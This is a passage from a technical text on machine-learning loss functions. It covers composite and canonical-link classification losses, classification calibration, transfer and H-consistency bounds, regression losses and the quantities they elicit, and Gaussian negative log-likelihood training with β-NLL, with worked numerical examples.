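For the logistic loss, the derivative of C is −q/(1 + e^v) + (1 − q)e^v/(1 + e^v), which is zero when e^v = q/(1 − q). At q = 0.7 this gives v = log(7/3) = 0.847. For the exponential loss, the derivative is zero when qe^(−v) = (1 − q)e^v, so at q = 0.7, e^(2v) = 7/3 and v = ½ log(7/3) = 0.424. For the squared loss, C(v) = 1 − 2(2q − 1)v + v², which is lowest at v = 2q − 1 = 0.4.

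With the hinge loss, by contrast, the conditional risk C is lowest at v = 1 whether q is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Between v = −1 and v = 1, C is 1 − (2q − 1)v, which for q = 0.7 is a straight line that falls until v = 1. Beyond that point, positive examples have zero loss and the loss on negative examples keeps growing, so C rises again.

All four outputs have the right sign. The first three losses also give a different output for each q, so we can recover 0.7 by applying the formula in the last column. (At q = 1 the logistic and exponential losses have no finite minimiser, because increasing v always lowers the loss.) No formula can recover q from the hinge output. If we set p = (1 + v)/2, the hinge loss between −1 and 1 becomes twice the absolute loss, which the forecaster with a 70 per cent belief minimised by reporting 1.

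### Composite losses and the canonical link

Three of these surrogates recover q because they are composite losses: each applies a proper scoring rule to a probability p that a link function F relates to the raw output by v = F(p). In terms of p, the logistic loss is −log p when the label is +1 and −log(1 − p) when it is −1, which is the log score. The squared loss is 4(1 − p)² and 4p² for the same two labels, which is four times the Brier score.

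The exponential loss becomes √((1 − p)/p) and √(p/(1 − p)). Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, derived this score and named it boosting loss. Its weight function is ½(p(1 − p))^(−3/2). At p = 0.5 the weight is 4, the same as for the log score, but at p = 0.01 it is about 508, compared with 101 for the log score. Boosting loss therefore depends even more heavily than log loss on extreme probabilities. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting works well in spite of its loss, because its models are flexible, and they don't expect the same loss to do as well in linear models.

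In a composite loss, the proper score determines which probability is best, and the link determines how hard the loss is to minimise. Since the score is lowest at p = q, the best output is v = F(q) for any invertible link, but the choice of link can greatly change the loss's shape as a function of v. For example, the Brier score (p − y)², with y now coded as 1 or 0, is not convex in v under the logistic link p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If y = 1, its slope in v is −2p(1 − p)², and the curve bends downwards wherever p is below 1/3. When a model wrongly gives the event probability 0.01, the slope is only −0.02, compared with −0.99 under the log score with the same link, which is about fifty times as steep.

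For each strictly proper score with a smooth entropy there is a link that avoids this problem. The canonical link is the function F whose derivative is the weight function:

F′(p) = w(p).

The derivatives of S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) are −(1 − p)w(p) and p·w(p), which we can write together as (p − y)w(p). Since v = F(p), the derivative of p with respect to v is 1/w(p). By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in v is

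(p − y)w(p) × 1/w(p) = p − y.

The second derivative is that of p, which is 1/w(p). This is positive whichever label occurs, so the loss is convex in v.

For the log score, integrating 1/(p(1 − p)) gives log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds, so the logistic loss is canonical. For the Brier score, w = 2 and the canonical link is 2p − 1 up to a constant, which is why the squared loss is convex. With this link, a linear model can output v = 1.4, which corresponds to a "probability" of 1.2. Log-odds cover the whole real line, so every output of a model using the logistic loss corresponds to a valid probability.

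A canonical link is sufficient for convexity but not necessary. The exponential loss is convex although its link, half the log-odds, is not canonical; the canonical link for the boosting loss would be (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)). Buja and colleagues observe that a canonical loss grows at most linearly in v, because its derivative, p − y, lies between −1 and 1. The exponential loss grows faster, so one badly misclassified example can dominate the gradient.

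If a linear model has an intercept, the gradient p − y averages to zero over the training examples at the minimum of the loss, so the average forecast equals the observed frequency of the event.

### Classification calibration

Classification requires only the correct sign, and a loss can provide that without recovering the probability. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss φ classification-calibrated if, for every q other than 0.5, the lowest conditional risk among outputs with the wrong sign (or zero) is strictly higher than the lowest conditional risk overall. This differs from forecast calibration, which concerns whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time.

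For convex losses they prove a simple criterion: φ is classification-calibrated exactly when the derivative φ′(0) exists and is negative. Half of the proof takes one line. The slope of the conditional risk at v = 0 is

C′(0) = qφ′(0) − (1 − q)φ′(0) = (2q − 1)φ′(0).

If q > 0.5 this is negative, so some positive v has a lower risk than v = 0. Since C is convex, no negative v can have a lower risk than v = 0, so every negative v has a higher risk than that positive v. All four losses in the table pass this test, including the hinge loss, whose kink is at 1 rather than at 0.

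Another loss from Bartlett and colleagues fails because of a kink at 0, even though it is strictly convex and always decreasing. Let φ(m) be e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. Moving v slightly to the right of 0 changes the risk at the rate −q + 2(1 − q), and moving it slightly to the left changes it at the rate 2q − (1 − q). Neither rate is negative when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, so v = 0 minimises the risk for every such q. A point with a 60 per cent chance of a positive label therefore gets the same output as one with a 40 per cent chance.

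### From excess surrogate risk to excess errors

Classification calibration concerns exact minimisers, but a trained model is only approximately optimal. A transfer bound limits such a model's excess 0–1 risk in terms of its excess surrogate risk. For now, we assume the learner can choose any function, so the Bayes risk is the baseline for both excess risks.

Fix an input and let θ = |2q − 1|, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. Under 0–1 loss, the wrong sign costs θ more than the right one. Under logistic loss, any output with the wrong sign has a conditional risk of at least log 2, its value at v = 0, while the best output achieves the entropy H(q). The wrong sign therefore costs at least

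ψ(θ) = log 2 − H(q) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)].

Both ψ and its first derivative are zero at θ = 0. Its second derivative is 1/(1 − θ²), which is at least 1, so ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2.

Let e(x) be the excess conditional 0–1 risk at x, which is θ if the sign is wrong and zero otherwise. The excess conditional log risk is then at least e(x)²/2 at every input. Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, we get

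excess log risk ≥ E[e(X)²]/2 ≥ (excess 0–1 risk)²/2,

which rearranges to

excess 0–1 risk ≤ √(2 × excess log risk).

An excess log risk of 0.02 therefore means the excess error rate is at most 0.2, and halving that bound requires cutting the excess log risk to a quarter. The inequality is nearly exact at q = 0.7, where predicting the wrong sign raises the error rate by 0.4 and the log risk by at least 0.082, which gives a bound of 0.406.

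The same argument works for the other losses. In the table below, E is the excess surrogate risk.

| Loss | Least cost of the wrong sign | At q = 0.7 | Bound on excess 0–1 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ψ(θ) above | 0.082 | √(2E) |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.083 | √(2E) |
| Squared | θ² | 0.16 | √E |
| Hinge | θ | 0.4 | E |

Bartlett and colleagues prove that the function in the second column cannot be improved without assumptions about the distribution. The worst cases have inputs where q is close to 0.5. If q is always at least 0.2 away from 0.5, a wrong sign adds at least 0.082/0.4 times as much to the excess log risk as to the excess 0–1 risk, so the excess 0–1 risk is at most 4.9 times the excess log risk. At an excess log risk of 0.005, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.024. Conditions under which q is only rarely close to 0.5 give intermediate rates. In *Beyond Tsybakov*,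 Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtain such rates from a weaker condition, which depends on how a given model differs from the best classifier.

On this measure the hinge loss seems better than the smooth losses because it has no curvature at v = 0. When q is close to 0.5, the conditional risk of a smooth loss has slope θφ′(0) and curvature φ″(0) at v = 0, so it can fall by at most about θ²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)), which is θ²/2 for the logistic loss. The conditional risk of the hinge loss keeps falling at the rate θ until v reaches 1.

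A convex loss can be both smooth, which makes it easy to optimise, and linear in its transfer bound, although many researchers had believed it could not be both. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) constructed such losses in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) give an explicit construction that keeps the loss exactly linear for margins between −1 and 1 and attaches a smooth convex tail with a matching slope at each end. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with corrupted labels, the many-class version outperformed the usual log loss by 2.6 per cent.

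Such a loss can still recover probabilities. With logistic tails, the best output at q = 0.7 is 1 + 0.847 = 1.847, so subtracting 1 from an output above 1 gives the log-odds. Outside the linear part, the loss equals twice the log loss of the recovered probability plus twice the 0–1 loss. Adding 0–1 loss to a strictly proper score keeps the score strictly proper and also gives the linear bound.

### More than two classes

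With K classes, the model outputs a score v_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

p_k = e^(v_k) / (e^(v_1) + … + e^(v_K)),

and softmax cross-entropy is the log score of the result, −log p_y, where y is the true class. Because the log score is strictly proper, its conditional risk is lowest when p equals the true probability vector q, which means v_k = log q_k plus any constant. For q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the scores (0.916, 0.405, 0) are optimal. Adding 10 to all of them changes nothing, so only differences between scores have a meaning.

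The loss equals log(e^(v_1) + … + e^(v_K)) − v_y, which is convex in the scores. Its derivative with respect to v_k is p_k − 1 for the true class and p_k for every other class, which is again the forecast minus the outcome.

The transfer bound also holds for any number of classes. Suppose the model's most probable class is j and the truly most probable class is i. The excess 0–1 risk is q_i − q_j. Since p_j ≥ p_i, this is at most (q_i − p_i) + (p_j − q_j), which is at most the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2d), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the excess log risk. Averaging over inputs gives the same bound as for two classes.

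The hinge loss is harder to extend. The version by Crammer and Singer compares the true class with its strongest rival:

max(0, 1 + (highest score among the other classes) − v_y).

If all scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the label. Now suppose one class leads the runner-up by a gap g > 0 and has true probability r. The loss is at least 1 − g when that class occurs and at least 1 + g otherwise, so the expected loss is at least

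1 + g(1 − 2r).

When r is below 0.5 this is greater than 1. With q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), no class reaches 0.5, so the unique optimum (up to a constant) is for all three scores to be equal. The optimum is the same for (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so no fixed rule for breaking ties is right in both cases. This cannot happen with two classes, because one of them has a probability above 0.5 unless they are equally likely.

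Summing the hinge loss over all rivals, as Weston and Watkins proposed, does not fully solve the problem. At q = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the best scores under their loss are (1, 1, 0), which tie the first two classes. Zhong proves negative results for both losses and a positive one for a version by Lee, Lin and Wahba, where the scores must sum to zero and the loss is the sum of max(0, 1 + v_k) over the wrong classes. The conditional risk is then the sum of (1 − q_k) max(0, 1 + v_k) over all classes. The quantities 1 + v_k sum to K, so the risk is lowest when the whole total is on the class with the smallest 1 − q_k, which is the most probable one. For q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the best scores are (2, −1, −1), with an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 2 for a three-way tie.

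Another approach is to start with a concave entropy and construct the loss from it. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (2020) does this for multiclass losses, including proper scores and hinge-like losses, and derives transfer bounds for them.

### When the learner cannot choose every function

All of these guarantees rely on an unrestricted choice of function. Within a restricted class, a classification-calibrated loss can lead to the worse of two classifiers. Suppose x = 1 occurs 70 per cent of the time and always has label +1, while x = 10 occurs 30 per cent of the time and always has label −1. The model is f_w(x) = wx, with no intercept. Any positive w misclassifies only x = 10, for an error rate of 0.3, and any negative w has an error rate of 0.7. The slope of the surrogate risk at w = 0 is

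φ′(0)(0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10) = −2.3φ′(0),

which is positive for every convex classification-calibrated loss. Every such loss therefore has its minimum at a negative w (for the logistic loss, w = −0.19), with an error rate of 0.7.

H-consistency bounds are transfer bounds for a particular model class, which this literature calls H. They compare the model with the best in its class, and include the minimizability gap, the cost of having to choose one function for all inputs. For logistic loss and a class that can produce any real output at each input, the bound is

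excess 0–1 risk + 0–1 gap ≤ √(2 × (excess log risk + log-loss gap)).

In the example, the logistic minimiser has an excess log risk of zero, an excess 0–1 risk of 0.4, a 0–1 gap of 0.3 and a log-loss gap of 0.597. The inequality becomes 0.7 ≤ 1.09, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. Zhong concedes that we cannot hope to estimate the gap or reduce it by training.

For such a class, the excess risk plus the gap equals the excess over the Bayes risk, so the inequality is the all-functions bound with its terms regrouped. Mohri and Zhong make the same assumption about the class in their theorem for the binary linear-core loss. The gain in this setting is therefore the linear rate, and the bound still cannot guarantee a good classifier when the gap is large.

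H-consistency bounds add more when the class limits the size of the outputs. Suppose there is a single input with q = 0.99 and the model's output must lie between −1 and 1. The best logistic output is v = 1, whose risk of 0.323 exceeds the Bayes risk of 0.056 by 0.267. The all-functions bound therefore allows an excess error rate of up to √(2 × 0.267) = 0.73. But with a single input the gap is zero, and v = 1 is the best output in the class, so the H-consistency bound correctly gives an excess error rate of zero.

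Zhong derives such bounds for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer, both with bounded weights. For the hinge loss and a linear model whose intercept is at most B in size, the surrogate side of the bound is divided by the smaller of B and 1. This factor comes from the point x = 0, where the model's output is at most B in size, so predicting the wrong sign may add very little to the hinge loss. With B = 0.1, the guarantee is ten times weaker than the usual one.

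*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives an extreme case of this weakness. It studies models that learn which of two answers a person prefers, by applying a surrogate loss to the difference between the answers' scores. If every model in the class must give similar answers similar scores, some pairs have scores that no model can separate by more than, say, 0.01. On such a pair, the best and worst models differ by only 0.01 in logistic loss, although the best always ranks the pair correctly and the worst never does. The paper proves that for such classes, which it considers typical of neural networks, every H-consistency bound is vacuous even when the minimizability gaps are zero. It attributes the failure to the lack of a margin, a minimum difference between the scores of the two answers.

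## Regression losses and the quantity each one estimates

Classification losses are used to predict the more probable label, and the composite ones also recover its probability. When the outcome is a number, such as the price of a house, a single prediction can estimate only one feature of the distribution of prices for similar houses, such as the mean or median, and the loss determines which one.

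People often choose the loss separately from the feature of the distribution they want to forecast, which can rank forecasters oddly. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and always forecast the true mean for the day, while a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The first forecaster had the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and an average percentage error about one eighteenth as large.

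### Consistent losses and elicitable quantities

Write L(a, y) for the loss of the prediction a when the outcome is y, and T(Q) for some feature of the distribution Q, such as its mean. The loss is consistent for T if

E[L(T(Q), Y)] ≤ E[L(a, Y)], with Y drawn from Q,

for every prediction a and every Q in the set of distributions under consideration. It is strictly consistent if equality holds only when a = T(Q). (If T has several values, as a median can, any of them counts as correct.) A feature is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it. Gneiting traces the word "consistent" to Murphy and Daan in 1985 and the idea of elicitability to Osband in the same year. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham gave it its name in 2008.

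Consistency is like properness, but for predictions that are single numbers instead of probability distributions. If L is consistent for T, then S(P, y) = L(T(P), y) is a proper scoring rule, as Gneiting shows. S is usually not strictly proper, because many distributions share the same mean or median. The input-by-input argument also applies, so a learner that minimises a strictly consistent loss over all functions predicts, at each x, the feature T of the outcomes at that x.

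### Means, medians and quantiles

Let m be the mean of Y. Since Y − m averages to zero, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (a − m)².

Only the second part depends on a, so the best prediction is the mean. The argument requires Y to have finite variance, because otherwise every prediction has infinite expected loss.

For absolute error, suppose we raise the prediction a by a small amount. The loss grows for outcomes below a and shrinks by the same amount for outcomes above it, so the expected loss changes at the rate

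P(Y ≤ a) − P(Y > a).

The slope of the expected absolute loss at a is negative while less than half of the probability lies below a and positive once more than half does, so the minimum is at the median. A yes-or-no event with probability 0.7, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, has median 1, so the earlier forecaster minimised expected absolute loss by reporting 1.

The pinball loss charges different rates for the two kinds of error. For a level α between 0 and 1, it is α(y − a) if the outcome is above the prediction and (1 − α)(a − y) otherwise. Raising a now changes the expected loss at the rate

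(1 − α)P(Y ≤ a) − αP(Y > a) = P(Y ≤ a) − α,

so the minimum is at the α-quantile, the point with a proportion α of the outcomes below it. Suppose a bakery loses 0.70 on each customer it turns away and 0.30 on each unsold loaf. Its loss is the pinball loss with α = 0.7, so it should bake the 0.7-quantile of demand.

Expectiles apply the same uneven weights to squared errors. The α-expectile is the prediction a at which

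α × (average amount by which Y exceeds a) = (1 − α) × (average amount by which Y falls short of a),

where outcomes on the other side count as zero. At α = 0.5 it is the mean. A quantile depends on how many outcomes lie on each side, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they are.

The Huber loss is half the squared error for errors up to a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond it. Its slope is the error clipped to between −δ and δ, so the best prediction is where the clipped errors average to zero. This is the centre of a symmetric distribution. For a skewed distribution, it usually lies between the median and the mean and depends on δ, so anyone who reports it should also report δ.

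The table applies these losses to five equally likely outcomes: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15.

| Loss | Formula | Quantity | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (y − a)² | mean | 5 |
| Absolute error | distance between a and y | median | 3 |
| Pinball, α = 0.7 | 0.7(y − a) if y > a, otherwise 0.3(a − y) | 0.7-quantile | 4 |
| Expectile, α = 0.7 | 0.7(y − a)² if y > a, otherwise 0.3(y − a)² | 0.7-expectile | 7.1 |
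| Huber, δ = 3 | ½(y − a)² for distances up to 3, then 3 × distance − 4.5 | depends on δ | 3.25 |

If the largest outcome were 150 instead of 15, the mean would rise to 32 and the expectile to 56.8. The other three predictions would not change.

### Other losses that estimate the mean

Squared error is one of many losses that estimate the mean. For any convex function φ, define the Bregman loss

L(a, y) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a),

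which is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at a. Taking expectations replaces y by m everywhere except in the first term, so

E[L(a, Y)] − E[L(m, Y)] = φ(m) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a).

This is the gap at m between φ and its tangent at a, which is never negative because φ is convex. If φ is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when a = m. Savage proved the converse in 1971, that under smoothness conditions every loss that is consistent for the mean has this form.

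Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error. Setting φ(y) = y log y gives y log(y/a) − y + a, which is half the Poisson deviance that statisticians use for counts. Setting φ(y) = −log y gives y/a − log(y/a) − 1, which is half the gamma deviance. The gamma deviance depends only on the ratio of outcome to prediction, so predicting 110 for an outcome of 100 gives the same loss as predicting 1,100 for 1,000. Under squared error, the second loss is 100 times the first. For the five outcomes above, all three losses are lowest when the prediction is 5.

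The probability of a yes-or-no event is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 or 0, so the proper scores for such events are also Bregman losses. Log loss is one of these, so it can be used to estimate the mean of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of a budget that a department spends.

Transforming the outcome before computing the loss can change the quantity that the loss estimates. Absolute error on the logarithm of the price still estimates the median price, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes. Squared error on the logarithm estimates the mean of the logarithm, which converts back to the geometric mean. The geometric mean is below the ordinary mean unless the outcome is constant. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries, fits a model with squared error on the logarithm of the cost of workers' compensation claims.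 The average claim in the training data was about 13,001, but the model's converted predictions averaged about 1,957, so the guide multiplies them by 6.64 to match the average claim.

### Percentage errors

The absolute percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome, |a − y|/y. It has no units, which makes it convenient for comparing errors across products or regions of different sizes. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used it.

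Suppose the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, so that the mean and the median are both 2. Predicting 2 gives percentage errors of 100, 0 and 33 per cent, an average of 44.4 per cent. Predicting 1 gives 0, 50 and 67 per cent, an average of 38.9 per cent. The average is lowest at 1, the smallest possible outcome.

Absolute percentage error divides each absolute error by y, which weights it by 1/y. Gneiting proves that if a loss is consistent for some feature of a distribution, multiplying it by a weight w(y) makes it consistent for the same feature of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its original probability times w(y). If the outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the outcome 1 has 6/11 of the reweighted probability and is the median. Percentage error therefore estimates the median of a distribution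 that gives small outcomes too much probability, and a company that uses it to rank sales forecasts will tend to select forecasts that are too low.

Percentage error is also infinite or undefined when an outcome is zero. A common variant for positive quantities, 2|a − y|/(y + a), never exceeds 2. In this example, its average is lowest when the prediction is 2, but it does not estimate the median in general. If the outcomes 1, 100 and 10,000 have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, predicting the median, 100, gives an average loss of 1.37, which is higher than the 1.19 from predicting 1.

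### Averages, transforms of averages and other metrics

Two of the most common regression metrics are not averages of a loss. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), and

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean of the test outcomes. On a fixed test set the denominator is the same for every model, so R² rises exactly when the MSE falls. MSE, RMSE and R² therefore rank models in the same order, and all three favour the model that comes closest to the conditional mean. As *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out, R² is negative for a model that does worse than predicting ȳ every time.

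| Type of metric | Examples | Which quantity it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a loss | MSE, mean absolute error (MAE), mean absolute percentage error, average pinball loss | the one for which the loss is consistent |
| Transform of such an average on a fixed test set | RMSE, R² | the same as the average |
| Neither | median absolute error, 90th percentile of the percentage errors, R² averaged over several test sets | needs its own analysis |

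R² values from different test sets are not comparable. An MSE of 4 gives an R² of 0.96 if the variance of the outcomes is 100, but 0 if it is 4. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) notes that metrics such as the median percentage error are defined only for a whole set of predictions. These metrics also ignore how large the biggest errors are.

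Averaging R² over many test sets changes what it estimates. Hydrologists do this with river flows, under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) proves that the best forecast is then a weighted mean, in which each series has a weight inversely proportional to the sum of its squared deviations from its own average. Suppose the flows in two seasons are (1, 3) in half of all years and (2, 12) in the other half, and the forecaster cannot tell which kind of year is coming. The ordinary means are 1.5 and 7.5. The squared deviations sum to 2 in the first kind of year and 50 in the second, so the first has 25 times the weight, and the best forecast is about (1.04, 3.35). The forecast for the second season is far below its ordinary mean because the wet years have so little weight. The paper also shows that the difference between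 the weighted and ordinary means disappears for long series under certain conditions on their spread.

Averaging RMSE across test sets has a similar effect. If each test set contains one example, its RMSE is the absolute error, so minimising the average estimates the median.

### Why variance needs the mean

Some features have no strictly consistent loss. Suppose L is strictly consistent for T, and T(Q₀) = T(Q₁) = t. Then t has a lower expected loss than any other prediction under both Q₀ and Q₁. The expected loss under a mixture of the two distributions is a weighted average of the expected losses under each, so t is also the unique best prediction for the mixture. An elicitable feature that equals t for both Q₀ and Q₁ must therefore equal t for every mixture of them.

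If a loss elicits a quantity and two distributions have the same value of it, every mixture of them must have that value too. Variance fails this condition. An outcome that is always 0 and an outcome that is always 1 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of the two has variance 0.25. No loss can therefore elicit the variance alone for all distributions. If the mean is known to be zero, the variance is the mean of y², and squared error on y² elicits it.

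The variance becomes elicitable once the prediction includes the mean. Squared error elicits the mean of Y, and applied to y² it elicits the mean of Y², so the sum of the two losses,

(y − a)² + (y² − b)²,

elicits both (provided that Y has a finite fourth moment). The variance is v = b − a². Converting (a, b) into (a, v) loses no information, so substituting b = v + a² gives a strictly consistent loss for the mean and variance together. The mixture argument no longer applies, because the outcomes that are always 0 and always 1 have different means and so do not share the same pair.

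The Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − a)²/v + log v, does the same job more conveniently. If the true mean and variance are m and s² > 0, its expected value is

(s² + (m − a)²)/v + log v.

For any v, the expected score is minimised at a = m. With a = m, its derivative with respect to v is (v − s²)/v², which is zero only at v = s². The score is therefore strictly consistent for the pair (mean, variance), although it is not strictly proper for whole distributions.

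Financial regulators face the same difficulty with expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5 per cent of cases. Gneiting proved that it is not elicitable and suggested that this might explain why there was so little work on evaluating forecasts of it. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) later proved that expected shortfall is elicitable together with the quantile that marks the start of the worst cases.

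### Squared and absolute error as likelihoods

If a model predicts a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an outcome is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

With σ² fixed, this is squared error times a constant, plus another constant, so minimising either gives the same μ. Including σ² as a prediction gives half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus a constant. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the NLL is

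log(2b) + |y − μ|/b,

where b is the scale. With b fixed, this is equivalent to absolute error.

On the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, the lowest MSE is 26 and the lowest MAE is 3.2. These values are in different units, so the two fits have to be compared by their likelihoods instead. The best Gaussian has an average NLL of 3.05 and the best Laplace distribution has 2.86, so the Laplace fits these data better.

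Squared error estimates the mean of any distribution with a finite variance, so using it does not require believing that the data are Gaussian. Likewise, absolute error estimates the median whether or not the data follow a Laplace distribution. In *Models as Approximations*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) treat the mean and the median as separate targets between which the analyst has to choose, rather than as two estimates of one parameter. They add that the Huber and pinball losses are also negative log-likelihoods, even if nobody would propose the corresponding distributions as models of the data. Tukey's biweight loss, however, is not a negative log-likelihood, because it stops growing for large errors and exponentiating its negative does not give a density.

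### When the variance depends on the input

House prices vary more in some districts than in others, so a model may predict a variance σ²(x) as well as a mean μ(x). Statisticians call such data heteroscedastic. Leaving out the constant, the loss on one example is ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), and its slopes are

- in the mean: (μ − y)/σ²
- in the variance: (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is the gradient of half the squared error, divided by σ²(x). An example with a predicted standard deviation of 1 therefore has a hundredth of the weight of an example with a predicted standard deviation of 0.1. This weighting is sensible if the predicted variances are right, because noisy examples contain less information about the mean. But a model that has not yet learned the pattern in some region also has large errors there, and the loss does not separate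 these errors from noise.

This can go wrong even with perfect optimisation. Suppose two equally common inputs have outcomes with means 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model must predict the same mean a at both. Minimising squared error gives a = 0.5. If the model instead minimises Gaussian negative log-likelihood and can choose a separate variance at each input, the best variance is 0.01 plus the squared error of the predicted mean. The loss is then half the average logarithm of the two variances, plus a constant. This average is −1.35 at a = 0.5 but −2.30 at a = 0.01 or a = 0.99, so the best model predicts the mean almost exactly at one input and treats its error at the other as noise.

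Training can get stuck in the same way when the model is flexible enough to fit everything. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer et al. (2022) trained a network on the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error it reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL it still fitted poorly after 10 million, whichever optimiser or architecture they tried. The network began with a roughly linear fit and large predicted variances. Wherever it then started to follow the curve, the predicted variance shrank, which gave those examples more weight and the badly fitted ones less and less influence.

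The proposed remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's NLL by σ^(2β), with β between 0 and 1, and treats this factor as a constant when computing slopes. The slope in the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0 this is the slope of the ordinary NLL, and at β = 1 it is the slope of half the squared error. At β = 0.5 the error μ − y is weighted by 1/σ instead of the ordinary NLL's 1/σ².

The factor must be held constant when differentiating the loss. If it is differentiated too, then at β = 1, with the mean already correct, the expected loss is ½σ² log σ² + ½s², which is lowest at σ² = 1/e whatever the true variance s². With the factor held constant, the expected slopes are zero at the true mean and variance. But this makes β-NLL a rule for updating the model rather than a parameterised loss function ℓ_f(z). For any smooth loss, the slope in μ changes with σ² at the same rate as the slope in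 σ² changes with μ, whereas under β-NLL the first rate is 1 − β times the second. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original NLL.

On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, the test RMSE was 0.00163 after training with the NLL, 0.00103 with squared error and 0.00096 with β-NLL (β = 0.5). Across twelve standard regression datasets, the NLL was statistically tied for the best RMSE on five, β-NLL with the same β on seven and squared error on all twelve. If only the mean matters, these results favour plain squared error.

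### Recent tests

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how serious the problem is. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks 50 times each on training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a strictly proper scoring rule for distributions over real numbers. On a bicycle-rental dataset with 100 training examples, the score of a single NLL-trained network typically differed from the 50-run average by 93.6 per cent, and only 5.9 per cent of runs came within 10 per cent of that average.

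Results were much steadier with β-NLL. Zhan and colleagues measured how closely the variance between runs followed a power-law decline as the training set grew, with an R² of 1 for a perfect match. This R² describes the stability of the score, not the accuracy of the predictions. On a robot-arm dataset, β-NLL raised it from 0.158 to 0.950, whereas ten random restarts raised it only to 0.583. Zhan and colleagues concede that these results do not establish the mechanism.

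Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see the optimisation failures. They trained larger modern networks on molecules, face images and tabular data, and decided when to stop training by the error of the predicted mean on held-out data. The table gives some of their test results, where lower is better. The last column is their method, which trains the mean with a constant variance and then fits a variable variance on held-out data.

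| Task and metric | Constant variance | NLL | β-NLL | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a photograph, MAE | 4.88 | 4.86 | 4.87 | 4.88 |
| Age from a photograph, NLL | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
| California house prices, MAE | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| California house prices, NLL | 0.663 | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.519 |
| Energy of a molecule, MAE | 5.64 | 5.89 | 5.48 | 5.64 |
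| Energy of a molecule, NLL | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.86 | −3.46 |

Here the NLL-trained means are at most about 4 per cent worse than those trained with constant variance, and on house prices they are better. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that other researchers saw poor means because they stopped training when validation NLL was lowest. That may explain some of the earlier reports, but it does not explain the sine curve, where the network was still stuck after 10 million updates. The failure seems real but seems to depend on the network and the data, so it is worth comparing the mean with that of a model trained on squared error.

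Jordahn and colleagues did find a different problem, which arises when a large network fits every training example exactly, noise included. Once y − μ is zero, the slope of the loss with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²), which is always positive, so training keeps shrinking σ², and does so faster as σ² approaches zero. The loss has no minimum, because log σ² falls without limit. The predicted variances of the NLL and β-NLL networks collapsed in this way, and their test NLLs were extremely poor until the researchers multiplied the variances by a constant fitted on held-out data. The values in the table include this correction. A single constant was enough because the collapsed variances often still ranked the examples in the right order, from least to most uncertain.

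## Density estimation by negative log-likelihood and its alternatives

A regression loss recovers one or two features of a distribution, such as its mean and variance. In density estimation, the model f gives the whole distribution, as a density p_f or, for discrete outcomes, as a probability for each outcome. The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), ℓ_f(z) = −log p_f(z). Some models cannot provide this density, so researchers train them with other proper scores.

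### The closest model in Kullback–Leibler divergence

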